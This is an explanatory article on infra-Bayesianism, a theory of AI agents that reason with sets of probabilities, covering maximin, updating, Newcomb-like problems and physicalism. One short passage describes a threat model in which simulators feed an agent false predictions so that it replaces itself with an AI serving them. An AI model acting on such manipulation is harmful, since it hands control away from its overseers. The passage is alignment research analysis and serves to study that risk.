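# Infra-Bayesianism: Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of agents with imprecise beliefs

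## What problem does infra-Bayesianism address, and why use sets of probabilities?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, have developed it since 2020 as part of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions over everything that might happen, instead of the single distribution a Bayesian agent holds. It judges each plan by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan.

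The theory grew out of Kosoy's posts on "incomplete models", hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Appel tried to combine these into one short post, but the mathematics did not work, and Kosoy then found a more general construction that included the earlier ideas as special cases. After five months of work, the two published *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* on the forum LessWrong on 26 August 2020. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote the text and filled out the proofs.

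Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda" for alignment. The post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the agenda as "desiderata-first", meaning that researchers first write down precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them. Any such proof must assume something about the world in which the algorithm will run. Most of learning theory relies on an assumption that is false for an agent in the real world, and infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without it.

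### An agent smaller than its world

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts, observes the result, and collects reward. A Bayesian hypothesis describes the environment completely by giving the probability of each possible next observation after every history of actions and observations. The agent starts with a prior, a list of hypotheses with weights that sum to one. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. To act, it needs a policy, a rule that specifies an action after every possible history. The best policy has the highest expected reward, averaged over the hypotheses by weight.

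Strong theorems cover this agent in what learning theorists call the realizable case, where the true environment is on its list with a weight above zero. For instance, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees that the agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities along the path its policy takes. In the non-realizable case, the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider, and the theorem no longer guarantees this.

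The harm this does varies. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, compares three coins. In each case the agent assumes that the flips are independent and the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it therefore gives heads on the next flip a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation the agent has.

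The third coin lands in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After those four runs the agent has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65. The next 16 flips are all heads. The agent has now seen 21 heads and 10 tails, so it gives heads a probability of 2/3, just before a run of 32 tails. The forecast keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever. More data does not help, because each run of errors lasts twice as long as the one before.

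Adding "runs that double" to the list would fix this particular agent, but Kosoy claims that no list can be long enough for an agent in the real world. Kosoy gave two reasons in a March 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. First, the agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them, and a world that contains the agent is more complex still. Second, self-reference creates a paradox, because an agent that held an exact prediction of its own next action could consult the prediction and do the opposite. Gelb calls this limit "irreflexivity".

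Other agents cause the same problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H, and then at least one player faces an opponent outside the class.

A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require running the hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and links and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either on large networks, yet a single query can tell them apart. For a network of *n* points with every possible link, the first answer is *n* and the second is 1. This works only because someone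 has already narrowed the truth to two candidates. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived. A learner for the real world would need a class of hypotheses that its designers can write down, that it can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. Kosoy has no theorem ruling out such a class but finds it extremely implausible that one exists.

Learning theorists usually respond to non-realizability with agnostic learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and aims only to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak explain that even when the task is only to label examples, some problems that are easy in the realizable case become computationally intractable in the agnostic one, and that in reinforcement learning the agnostic problem usually requires an infeasible amount of data. Infra-Bayesianism instead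 keeps the assumption that some hypothesis on the agent's list is true, but allows the hypotheses to be incomplete.

### Credal sets, lower expectation and maximin

An incomplete hypothesis has to leave some questions open, without assigning probabilities to the possible answers. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. A credal set represents this uncertainty mathematically. It is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary.

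Given a credal set C and a quantity *f*, such as a reward, the lower expectation of *f* is the smallest expected value it takes over the set:

E_C[*f*] = min { E_P[*f*] : P ∈ C }

Now let C(π) be the set of distributions over histories that could result if the agent follows policy π. The maximin rule picks the policy whose worst-case expected reward is highest:

π* = arg max over π of min { E_P[reward] : P ∈ C(π) }

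The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a small example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and blue has anything from 0 to 2/3. Each of four bets pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning | Lower expectation |
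|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also IV to III. No single distribution can justify both choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Maximin over the credal set gives both preferences.

Most of this machinery is older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set" in the 1970s. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi held that on thin evidence a precise probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and required an agent's set to be nonempty and convex. In Levi's theory, the agent updates by conditioning each member of the set separately. Kosoy and Appel keep the set but drop that method of updating, because it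 can lead a maximin agent to abandon its earlier plan. In the 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around lower previsions, which are in effect lower expectations.

Maximin did not come from Levi or Walley. Levi allowed any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Walley favoured a more permissive rule, which Bradley discusses in a thesis on scientific uncertainty. It rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules with maximin and several others. Permissive rules often leave several acceptable options.

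The axioms behind maximin come from economics. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if by maximin over a closed convex set of distributions. They weakened the classical independence axiom, so that a preference must stay unchanged only when both options are mixed with the same sure payoff. They also assumed a preference for hedging, meaning that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Kosoy and Appel also favor maximin because a worst-case value is a lower bound that can be proved mathematically. Kosoy told Filan about having only vaguely heard of imprecise probability before coming up with the idea, and said the main novelty was connecting it with reinforcement learning.

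### Betting against Omega

Gelb uses a bet called "Dutch-booking Bayesians" to show that the choice between one distribution and many affects how an agent fares. The answers to two yes-or-no questions, A and B, are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, a being that knows the answers and can predict its opponent, asks one of the two questions. The opponent may bet yes, bet no, or refuse. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

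Bob is a Bayesian, with one joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. Suppose he hears question A. Under any distribution, he now gives either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 1/2, so he bets on the likelier answer, expecting to gain at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. Being suspicious of Omega does not stop him, because suspicion can only shift probability from one answer to the other, and he can bet on either. But Omega has predicted how Bob would bet on each question. Both bets would be right with probability 1/4. In the other 3/4 of cases, Omega asks a question Bob would get wrong. Bob's actual expected value is therefore 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 per round.

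Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every joint distribution in which the answers are fair and independent, and it leaves Omega's choice of question open. If she plans to bet yes on both questions, the set contains a distribution in which Omega asks a question she would lose whenever there is one, and her expected payoff under it is −0.475. The same is true of every other pair of bets. If she bets on only one question, her expected payoff can be as low as −0.5, because Omega can ask that question exactly when she would lose. Refusing to bet earns 0 under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

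A Dutch book, in the standard sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, is a set of bets that guarantees a net loss. The name doesn't quite fit Bob's case, because he wins one round in four. His position matches a weaker notion that Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, apply to Bayesians with wrong models, because he accepts every bet and loses in expectation under the true probabilities. The difference hardly matters over many rounds.

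A more serious question is whether Bob could escape and stay a Bayesian. He has at least three ways out.

- He could drop the assumption that his bet has no effect on the answer. If he believes that saying "yes" makes "no" the right answer with probability 3/4, and the other way round, he will refuse. Gelb mentions this exit and calls the resulting causal structure odd. It would also mislead him elsewhere: if Bob wanted the answer to A to be yes for some other reason, he would bet no in order to bring it about.
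- He could toss a coin that Omega cannot foresee. His bets would then be right half the time, and he would earn 0.05 a round, which is more than Ingrid gets. By his own reckoning, though, a coin toss never beats the better side of the bet, so he has no reason to toss. Appel and Kosoy also decline to assume a private source of randomness. In their theory a random number generator is part of the environment, which may bias it or read it.
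- He could adopt the hypothesis that Omega's question depends on his whole policy, and choose the policy with that in mind. Ordinary probabilities would then tell him to refuse. The price is a hypothesis that contains a model of Bob, which irreflexivity rules out in general, and a decision rule that lets his own policy count as a cause of, or evidence about, what Omega has already done.

So the example defeats a Bayesian agent that assumes its policy doesn't affect the world and that cannot hide its choices. The usual Bayesian agent in reinforcement learning fits this description, but not every agent with precise probabilities does. Agents with imprecise probabilities are not safe from all exploitation either. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) argues that, under very general conditions, any agent that cares about the difference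 between known and unknown odds will accept a series of choices that makes it lose something for no gain. A maximin agent cares about that difference. Its best defence is probably Kosoy and Appel's update rule, which they designed to hold the agent to its original plan.

### Laws, Murphy and the meteor

Ingrid's credal set fixed the odds of the answers and left Omega's behaviour open. Every infra-Bayesian hypothesis is likewise a partial description of the environment. Such a hypothesis is now called a law, though the 2020 posts call it a belief function.

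Suppose a world is an endless sequence of bits that obeys the law "every even bit is 0, and the rest is unconstrained". The corresponding credal set contains all distributions that give probability 1 to the even bits being 0. The odd bits are fair coin tosses under some of these distributions, and under others they are the binary digits of pi or a sequence that no computer program could produce. An agent that relies on this law will bet heavily that the next even bit is 0 but refuse an even-odds bet on any odd bit.

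Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over such a set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits too, and the agent must be able to compute them. A Bayesian who works this way is therefore certain that the whole world is simple enough to compute, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief", and a false one. The law, by contrast, commits the agent only to a simple pattern in half the bits.

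When the agent can act, a law assigns a credal set of histories to each policy. Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary, called Murphy, who sees the whole policy, as Omega did, and then picks the worst member of that set. The agent need not believe that the world is hostile, because Murphy is a device for computing a guarantee. In a world that isn't hostile, the agent will usually do better than the guarantee.

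The agent does not know in advance which laws hold, so it has an ordinary prior over many of them. Perhaps all even bits are 0, perhaps they are all 1, perhaps each bit determines the next. If law *i* has weight ζ(*i*) and gives policy π the credal set Cᵢ(π), the value of the policy is

V(π) = Σᵢ ζ(*i*) · min { E_P[reward] : P ∈ Cᵢ(π) }

The agent takes the worst case within each law, then a weighted average across laws. If the real world obeys some law on the list, the hope is that the agent will learn this and exploit it. Regret measures how quickly it can do so. It is the gap between the reward that the best policy for the true law guarantees and the reward the agent obtains.

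Kosoy and Appel also use the average across laws to answer the most natural objection, that an agent which plans for the worst will never do anything because almost any action could end in disaster. A commenter on the founding post gave the example of a gambler choosing among slot machines in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling. If Murphy can always send the meteor, every machine has the same worst case, and the gambler has no reason to prefer the one that pays best.

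Appel replied that the agent should treat the meteor as one hypothesis among several. Suppose it gives 95% probability to a law under which the machines work normally and 5% to a law under which anything can happen, including the meteor. For illustration, let the good machine be worth 0.8, the poor one 0.5, and death 0. The good machine then scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76, and the poor one scores 0.475. The meteor law adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect which machine the agent chooses. The same is true of any law under which the agent's choice makes no difference, such as one where a meteor of bliss makes everything wonderful whatever the agent does.

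The commenter further objected that a meteor does not make all actions equal, since saying tearful goodbyes would still have some value. Suppose goodbyes are worth 0.3 on an ordinary day and 0.1 if the meteor comes. With the 95–5 prior they score 0.29, and the gambler plays the good machine. If the agent instead has no odds on the meteor and puts both possibilities inside one law, the good machine has a worst case of 0 and goodbyes have a worst case of 0.1, so the agent says goodbye. Appel agreed with the commenter about this second agent.

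The reply therefore works only for an agent whose prior gives substantial weight to laws that put a limit on disaster. Many disasters besides meteors are possible, and each limit adds a fact about the world that the laws must describe correctly. An agent that needs enough of these limits again needs the detailed world model it could not have.

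## How does the agent update its beliefs, and how does it act when its choices are predicted?

An agent could in principle choose a complete policy at the start and never update. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so in practice the agent has to work out what to do as its observations arrive. Kosoy and Appel therefore wanted an update rule with dynamic consistency, meaning that after an observation the agent still prefers what its earlier plan prescribed for that case. Ordinary conditioning has this property for a Bayesian whose environment reacts only to its actions, but not for a maximin agent with a credal set.

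### Why conditioning each distribution fails

Kosoy and Appel show the failure with two small environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". COPY gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads" when the coin lands heads, and 0.5 for either answer when it lands tails. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

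| Policy | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads, conditioning leaves both environments in the set, because heads has probability 1/2 in each. Saying "heads" then gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

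A reader of the post found a small change that turns this tie into a reversal. Suppose that in REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" when the coin lands heads gives 0.1 instead of 0. Before the coin lands, always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.3. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent breaks its plan and says "heads".

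The comparison after heads goes wrong because it omits the tails branch. Under the original plan, that branch contributed 0.5 to the agent's expected reward in COPY (half of 1) and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS (half of 0.5). Suppose the agent adds these amounts back and still weights the heads branch by its original probability of 1/2. In the original example, "tails" then scores 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while "heads" scores 1 and 0.25. The worst cases are 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", the same as before the coin landed.

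### A-measures and the two-step update

To do this in general, the agent has to store two numbers with each distribution: the reward it expected from branches that did not happen, and a scale that records how well the distribution predicted the observations. If one distribution gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, an agent that conditioned both without keeping the scale would ignore this fifty-fold difference.

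An a-measure, short for "affine measure", holds both numbers. It is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is the scale and b ≥ 0 is the offset. For a reward function *f* with values between 0 and 1, the value of the a-measure is λE_μ[*f*] + b. An infradistribution H is a closed, convex set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest of their values:

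E_H[*f*] = min { λE_μ[*f*] + b : (λμ, b) ∈ H }

The set must also be normalized, so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1, respectively. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. The full definition also allows sa-measures (signed affine measures), which may have negative parts if b is large enough to offset them. Including them never changes a worst case, and it ensures that any two sets with the same lower expectations are identical.

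Suppose the agent observes an event L. Let 1_L equal 1 for histories in L and 0 for all others, and let *g* be the reward that the agent's plan earns in each history outside L. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a compact form of the update:

1. Restrict each measure to L, and add the value of the unrealized branches to the offset: (λμ, b) → (λμ·1_L, b + λE_μ[(1 − 1_L)·*g*]).
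2. Renormalize. Let e₀ and e₁ be the lower expectations of the constant rewards 0 and 1 after step 1. Subtract e₀ from every offset, then divide every measure and every offset by e₁ − e₀.

In the coin example, the agent plans to say "tails" if it sees tails, and then it sees heads. The table gives each measure's total weight and offset.

| Stage | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the coin lands | weight 1, offset 0 | weight 1, offset 0 |
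| After step 1 | weight 0.5, offset 0.5 | weight 0.5, offset 0.25 |
| After step 2 | weight 1, offset 0.5 | weight 1, offset 0 |

Here e₀ is 0.25 and e₁ is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so step 2 subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. Saying "tails" now has a worst case of 0.5, from COPY, and saying "heads" has a worst case of 0, from REVERSE HEADS. The earlier worst cases were 0.5 and 0.25, and the ranking is the same because step 2 applies the same subtraction and division to every score.

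With a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. If the agent starts with (μ, 0) and *c* is the expected reward outside L, step 1 produces (μ·1_L, *c*), so e₀ = *c* and e₁ = *c* + μ(L). Step 2 subtracts *c* and divides by μ(L), which leaves μ conditioned on L. The reward outside L cancels, so a Bayesian agent doesn't need to track it.

An agent with a prior over many laws updates each law this way and multiplies the law's weight by its e₁ − e₀. For a single distribution, this factor is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. For an infradistribution, it measures how much what happens after the observation could raise the worst case, so a law gets zero weight if nothing after the observation could raise its worst case.

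### Walley's rule and the price of consistency

Walley's theory updates by the generalized Bayes rule, which Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, states in terms of a bet that someone calls off unless an event G occurs. The updated lower expectation of *f* is the price *x* at which this bet is worth exactly nothing in the worst case:

E_C[1_G·(*f* − *x*)] = 0

If every distribution in the credal set gives G a positive probability, the agent can also get *x* by conditioning each distribution on G separately and taking the smallest resulting expectation of *f*.

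The rule keeps an agent's prices before and after an observation coherent. Part of coherence, as lecture slides from NC State University (2022) explain, is that if an agent would pay more for a gamble after the observation than before it, whatever it observes, then its original price was too low. The agent in the coin example meets this requirement, since it values always saying "tails" at 0.5 beforehand, at 0 after heads and at 0.5 after tails. But coherence constrains the price of each gamble separately, so the ranking of two gambles can still change.

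Whether that matters depends on the decision rule. Under Walley's permissive rule, always saying "tails" and matching the coin are both acceptable before and after the coin lands, because neither is better in both environments. The example then causes no conflict. Wheeler therefore prefers to keep the generalized Bayes rule and choose a suitable decision rule. Kosoy and Appel instead keep maximin and change the update rule.

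Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, argue that this kind of inconsistency arises because the game has changed. They imagine the agent playing against a bookie who chooses a distribution from the set, and show that the best policy depends on what the bookie knows when choosing. In the coin example, an agent that conditions each distribution lets Murphy choose again after the coin lands heads. With the offsets, Murphy must choose one environment for both branches.

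Economists have found other ways to make an agent consistent. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, show that dynamic consistency implies "rectangular" sets of priors, which include every combination of their members' predictions on different branches. In the coin example, a rectangular set would therefore include an environment that behaves like COPY after heads and like REVERSE HEADS after tails. Always saying "tails" and matching the coin would then each guarantee 0.25 beforehand, and the agent would still be indifferent between them after seeing the coin. The agent becomes consistent by giving up its knowledge that one environment governs both branches, and its best guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

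Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the original set but, after an observation, apply Bayes' rule only to some of its members, which are selected partly according to the agent's preferences. Infra-Bayesian updating depends on preferences in a similar way, because *g* contains both the reward function and the agent's plan for the other branch. Suppose the agent had planned to say "heads" on tails. The offsets would then be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should now say "heads". The right answer has reversed only because the agent had a different plan for tails, which did not happen. The coin and the two environments are the same as before.

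Unlike a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent cannot keep its beliefs separate from its goals. Two agents with the same initial set and the same evidence may end up with different infradistributions because their goals differ. The agent must also estimate how much utility it would have received on branches it will never visit, which could take a lot of computation in a complicated world.

The reader who proposed the 0.1 variant doubted that this was worth it and asked why the agent should defer to its past self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective too. She also gave a more specific reason from learning theory. Regret bounds measure performance from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm that aims to satisfy them should keep evaluating its choices from that standpoint. This is a good reason to make a learning algorithm dynamically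 consistent, but it does not show that every rational agent must be.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

The offset makes an agent's choice depend on what it would have done in other circumstances, and some environments depend on this too. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Omega, a perfect predictor, has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

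Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. It recommends two-boxing, because the choice can no longer change what is in the box. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the world and recommends one-boxing. The difficulty for infra-Bayesianism is how to represent Omega, because Omega reacts to the agent's policy, whereas the usual environments of reinforcement learning react to its actions.

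Kosoy and Appel replace the one environment that depends on the policy with a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made. The opaque box is full in one and empty in the other. With this set alone, the agent would two-box, because Murphy could give a one-boxer the empty box, for a worst case of $0, while a two-boxer would be sure of at least $1,000.

They therefore add a rule called the "Nirvana trick". If the agent ever acts against the prediction built into its environment, it goes to Nirvana, a state of maximal reward.

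| Built-in prediction | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (box full) | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Two-boxing (box empty) | Nirvana | $1,000 |

Murphy avoids Nirvana by choosing the environment with the accurate prediction. One-boxing then guarantees $1 million and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

The trick is not evidence for worst-case reasoning. Kosoy agreed with a reader that an agent that assumes the best case would also one-box if a wrong prediction carried a reward of minus infinity. The trick works because wrong predictions never determine the agent's choice.

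Deciding how good Nirvana must be is harder. Kosoy and Appel consider an infinite reward, which covers more problems but makes the mathematics ugly, and a reward of 1 at every later step, which is more elegant and fits learning theory better. Appel illustrated the difference with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay for the ride later. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time, and surviving is worth 0.4 to a traveller who pays and 0.5 to one who doesn't, while death is worth 0. A traveller who would pay should expect 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396.

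But Murphy can choose the environment in which the driver predicts that the traveller won't pay. The traveller then has only a 1% chance of surviving to prove the driver wrong. If Nirvana is worth 1, this environment scores 0.01, and Murphy chooses it. Paying still beats refusing, which scores 0.005, but the margin is so small that a slight change to the problem could lead to the wrong choice. If Nirvana is worth 100, the same environment scores 1, and Murphy chooses the accurate prediction instead. A finite Nirvana therefore works well only when the agent has a good chance to contradict a false prediction.

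The resulting behaviour is close to that of updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its initial standpoint and then follows it whatever it observes. An infra-Bayesian agent also ranks whole policies from that standpoint, and its update rule lets it reach the same decisions one step at a time. On AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, but later work has found exceptions.

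### Repeated predictions and pseudocausality

Gelb gives a more systematic treatment in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of the 2025 sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in which the agent's actions change a hidden state that the agent sees only through observations. In an ordinary POMDP, each state and action determine a probability distribution over the next state. A supra-POMDP replaces this distribution with a set of distributions, from which Murphy chooses one.

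For Newcomb-like problems, the hidden state contains the policy that Omega has predicted and the observations so far. Murphy chooses the predicted policy at the start of each round. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the game follows the problem's rules. If the agent does anything else, the model has reached a logical contradiction and that branch's probability disappears. The missing probability counts as a reward of 1, so no separate Nirvana is necessary. Appel has written that the Nirvana trick began as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now follows from the mathematics.

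This law lists every policy the agent might have without specifying which one it has. It therefore needs no model of the agent, unlike Bob's hypothesis that Omega's question depends on his policy.

Newcomb's problem is an easy test. Kosoy notes that an ordinary reinforcement learner also learns to one-box if it plays repeatedly, because one-boxing consistently earns more. Two other problems are harder.

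- In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average. One who would refuse loses $10,000 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as does causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites.
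- In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Causal and evidential decision theory both refuse once the coin has landed heads, and the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

The exception is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Suppose Omega fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. The best policy is to one-box on a full box, which earns $1 million. But Murphy can choose the prediction that the agent would two-box, which leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction. The most it can guarantee itself is $1,000, by taking both boxes when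 the large one is empty. This guarantee is the same whatever the agent would do with a full box, so it has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn $1 million.

Gelb's pseudocausality condition excludes such cases. A problem satisfies it if, for some optimal policy π*, every policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π* is also optimal. In other words, any worse policy must differ from π* in some situation that can arise under the worse policy. The transparent problem violates this condition because an agent that always two-boxes differs from the best policy only in what it would do with a full box, which it never sees.

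Gelb proves that if a problem is pseudocausal, the best guaranteed result in the supra-POMDP approaches the best result in the actual problem as the number of rounds grows. Policies that are optimal for the supra-POMDP in this limit are also optimal for the problem. This matters for a learning agent only if the right supra-POMDP is among its hypotheses.

| Problem | Best policy | Does the infra-Bayesian agent find it? |
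|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse to pay | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, Omega predicts the response to an empty box | One-box if empty, two-box if full | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, Omega predicts the response to a full box | One-box if full | Not reliably |
| The same, with a noisy Omega | Two-box if empty, one-box if full | Yes, over many rounds |

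A small amount of noise is enough to restore pseudocausality. Suppose that when Omega predicts the agent would two-box on seeing the large box full, it still fills the box with probability ε. An agent that one-boxes on a full box then has a chance to contradict a false prediction in every round. The probability that the prediction goes uncontradicted for *n* rounds is (1 − ε)ⁿ. In a single round the agent still has no reason to prefer one-boxing on a full box, but over enough rounds this becomes the best policy. If ε is 0.01, a false prediction has a 37% chance of going uncontradicted for 100 rounds and less than a 1% chance for 500.

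Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation that Omega predicts, and it chooses correctly even in the noiseless case. Gelb regards the infra-Bayesian approach as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that a learning agent can run it as code. Kosoy leans towards thinking that we should not expect agents to succeed in cases like the noiseless one. No real predictor is perfect, so the problem in practice is more likely to be slow learning. The rarer Omega's errors are, the more rounds the agent needs before it can rely on them.

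## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism describe an agent that is part of the world?

The hypotheses described so far can contain a predictor that knows the agent's policy, but none of them describes the machine that receives the observations and chooses the actions. Kosoy and Appel call an agent that is left out of its own hypotheses "Cartesian". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the difficulties this creates, points out that a real agent is a physical system like any other, made of parts that can change. A Cartesian agent cannot represent the fact that someone built it, or that someone could alter or destroy it.

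The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, named the problem of learning without this boundary "naturalized induction". Kosoy and Appel proposed a solution, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021.

### The cost of bridge rules

A theory of physics describes fields or particles, while an agent sees the pixels of a camera. To test the theory, a Cartesian agent has to add "bridge rules", which translate physical states into observations and actions into physical effects. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws of physics do. This is a problem for an agent that uses Occam's razor, because it gives less weight to longer hypotheses.

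Kosoy described one consequence to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an April 2022 episode of AXRP. Someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black. The agent considers the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. This event is simple to describe in terms of what the agent observes, so the hypothesis is barely longer than ordinary physics and gets substantial weight. But a law of physics that mentions the camera would be absurd, because the camera is a complicated physical object with no special importance.

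A Cartesian agent also has difficulty with theories of origins. People count it in evolution's favour that it explains why humans exist, but a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it has nothing to explain.

The long bridge rules could also make the agent easy to deceive. Suppose beings in some universe with simple laws simulate the agent and write the simulated observations somewhere easy to describe. The hypothesis "I am in that simulation" then needs much shorter bridge rules. If its total description is 100 bits shorter, the agent considers the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the real world. The simulators can then give the agent a false prediction that leads it to do something irreversible, such as replacing itself with an AI that serves them.

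One could object that bridge rules might take only a kilobyte or so, and that an ideal learner would pick them up after a modest number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel reply that each extra bit can slow a practical learner far more. For example, an agent that must guess an *n*-digit password, and earns a reward only for getting all of it right, needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. This answers the objection about speed, although nobody has yet proved that a physicalist agent learns faster.

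### Computational facts and physical states

A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from no particular point of view. It is a joint belief about what programs output and what state the physical universe is in. The state can be a whole history, and each hypothesis may describe it in its own terms, such as atoms or tennis balls.

Suppose a robot's program receives the colour of a room, red or green, and returns one bit, 0 to raise the left hand and 1 to raise the right. This can be treated as two programs, Red and Green, that each output one bit. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program, so here there are four: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with Red's output first. Only one is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't done the computation doesn't know which.

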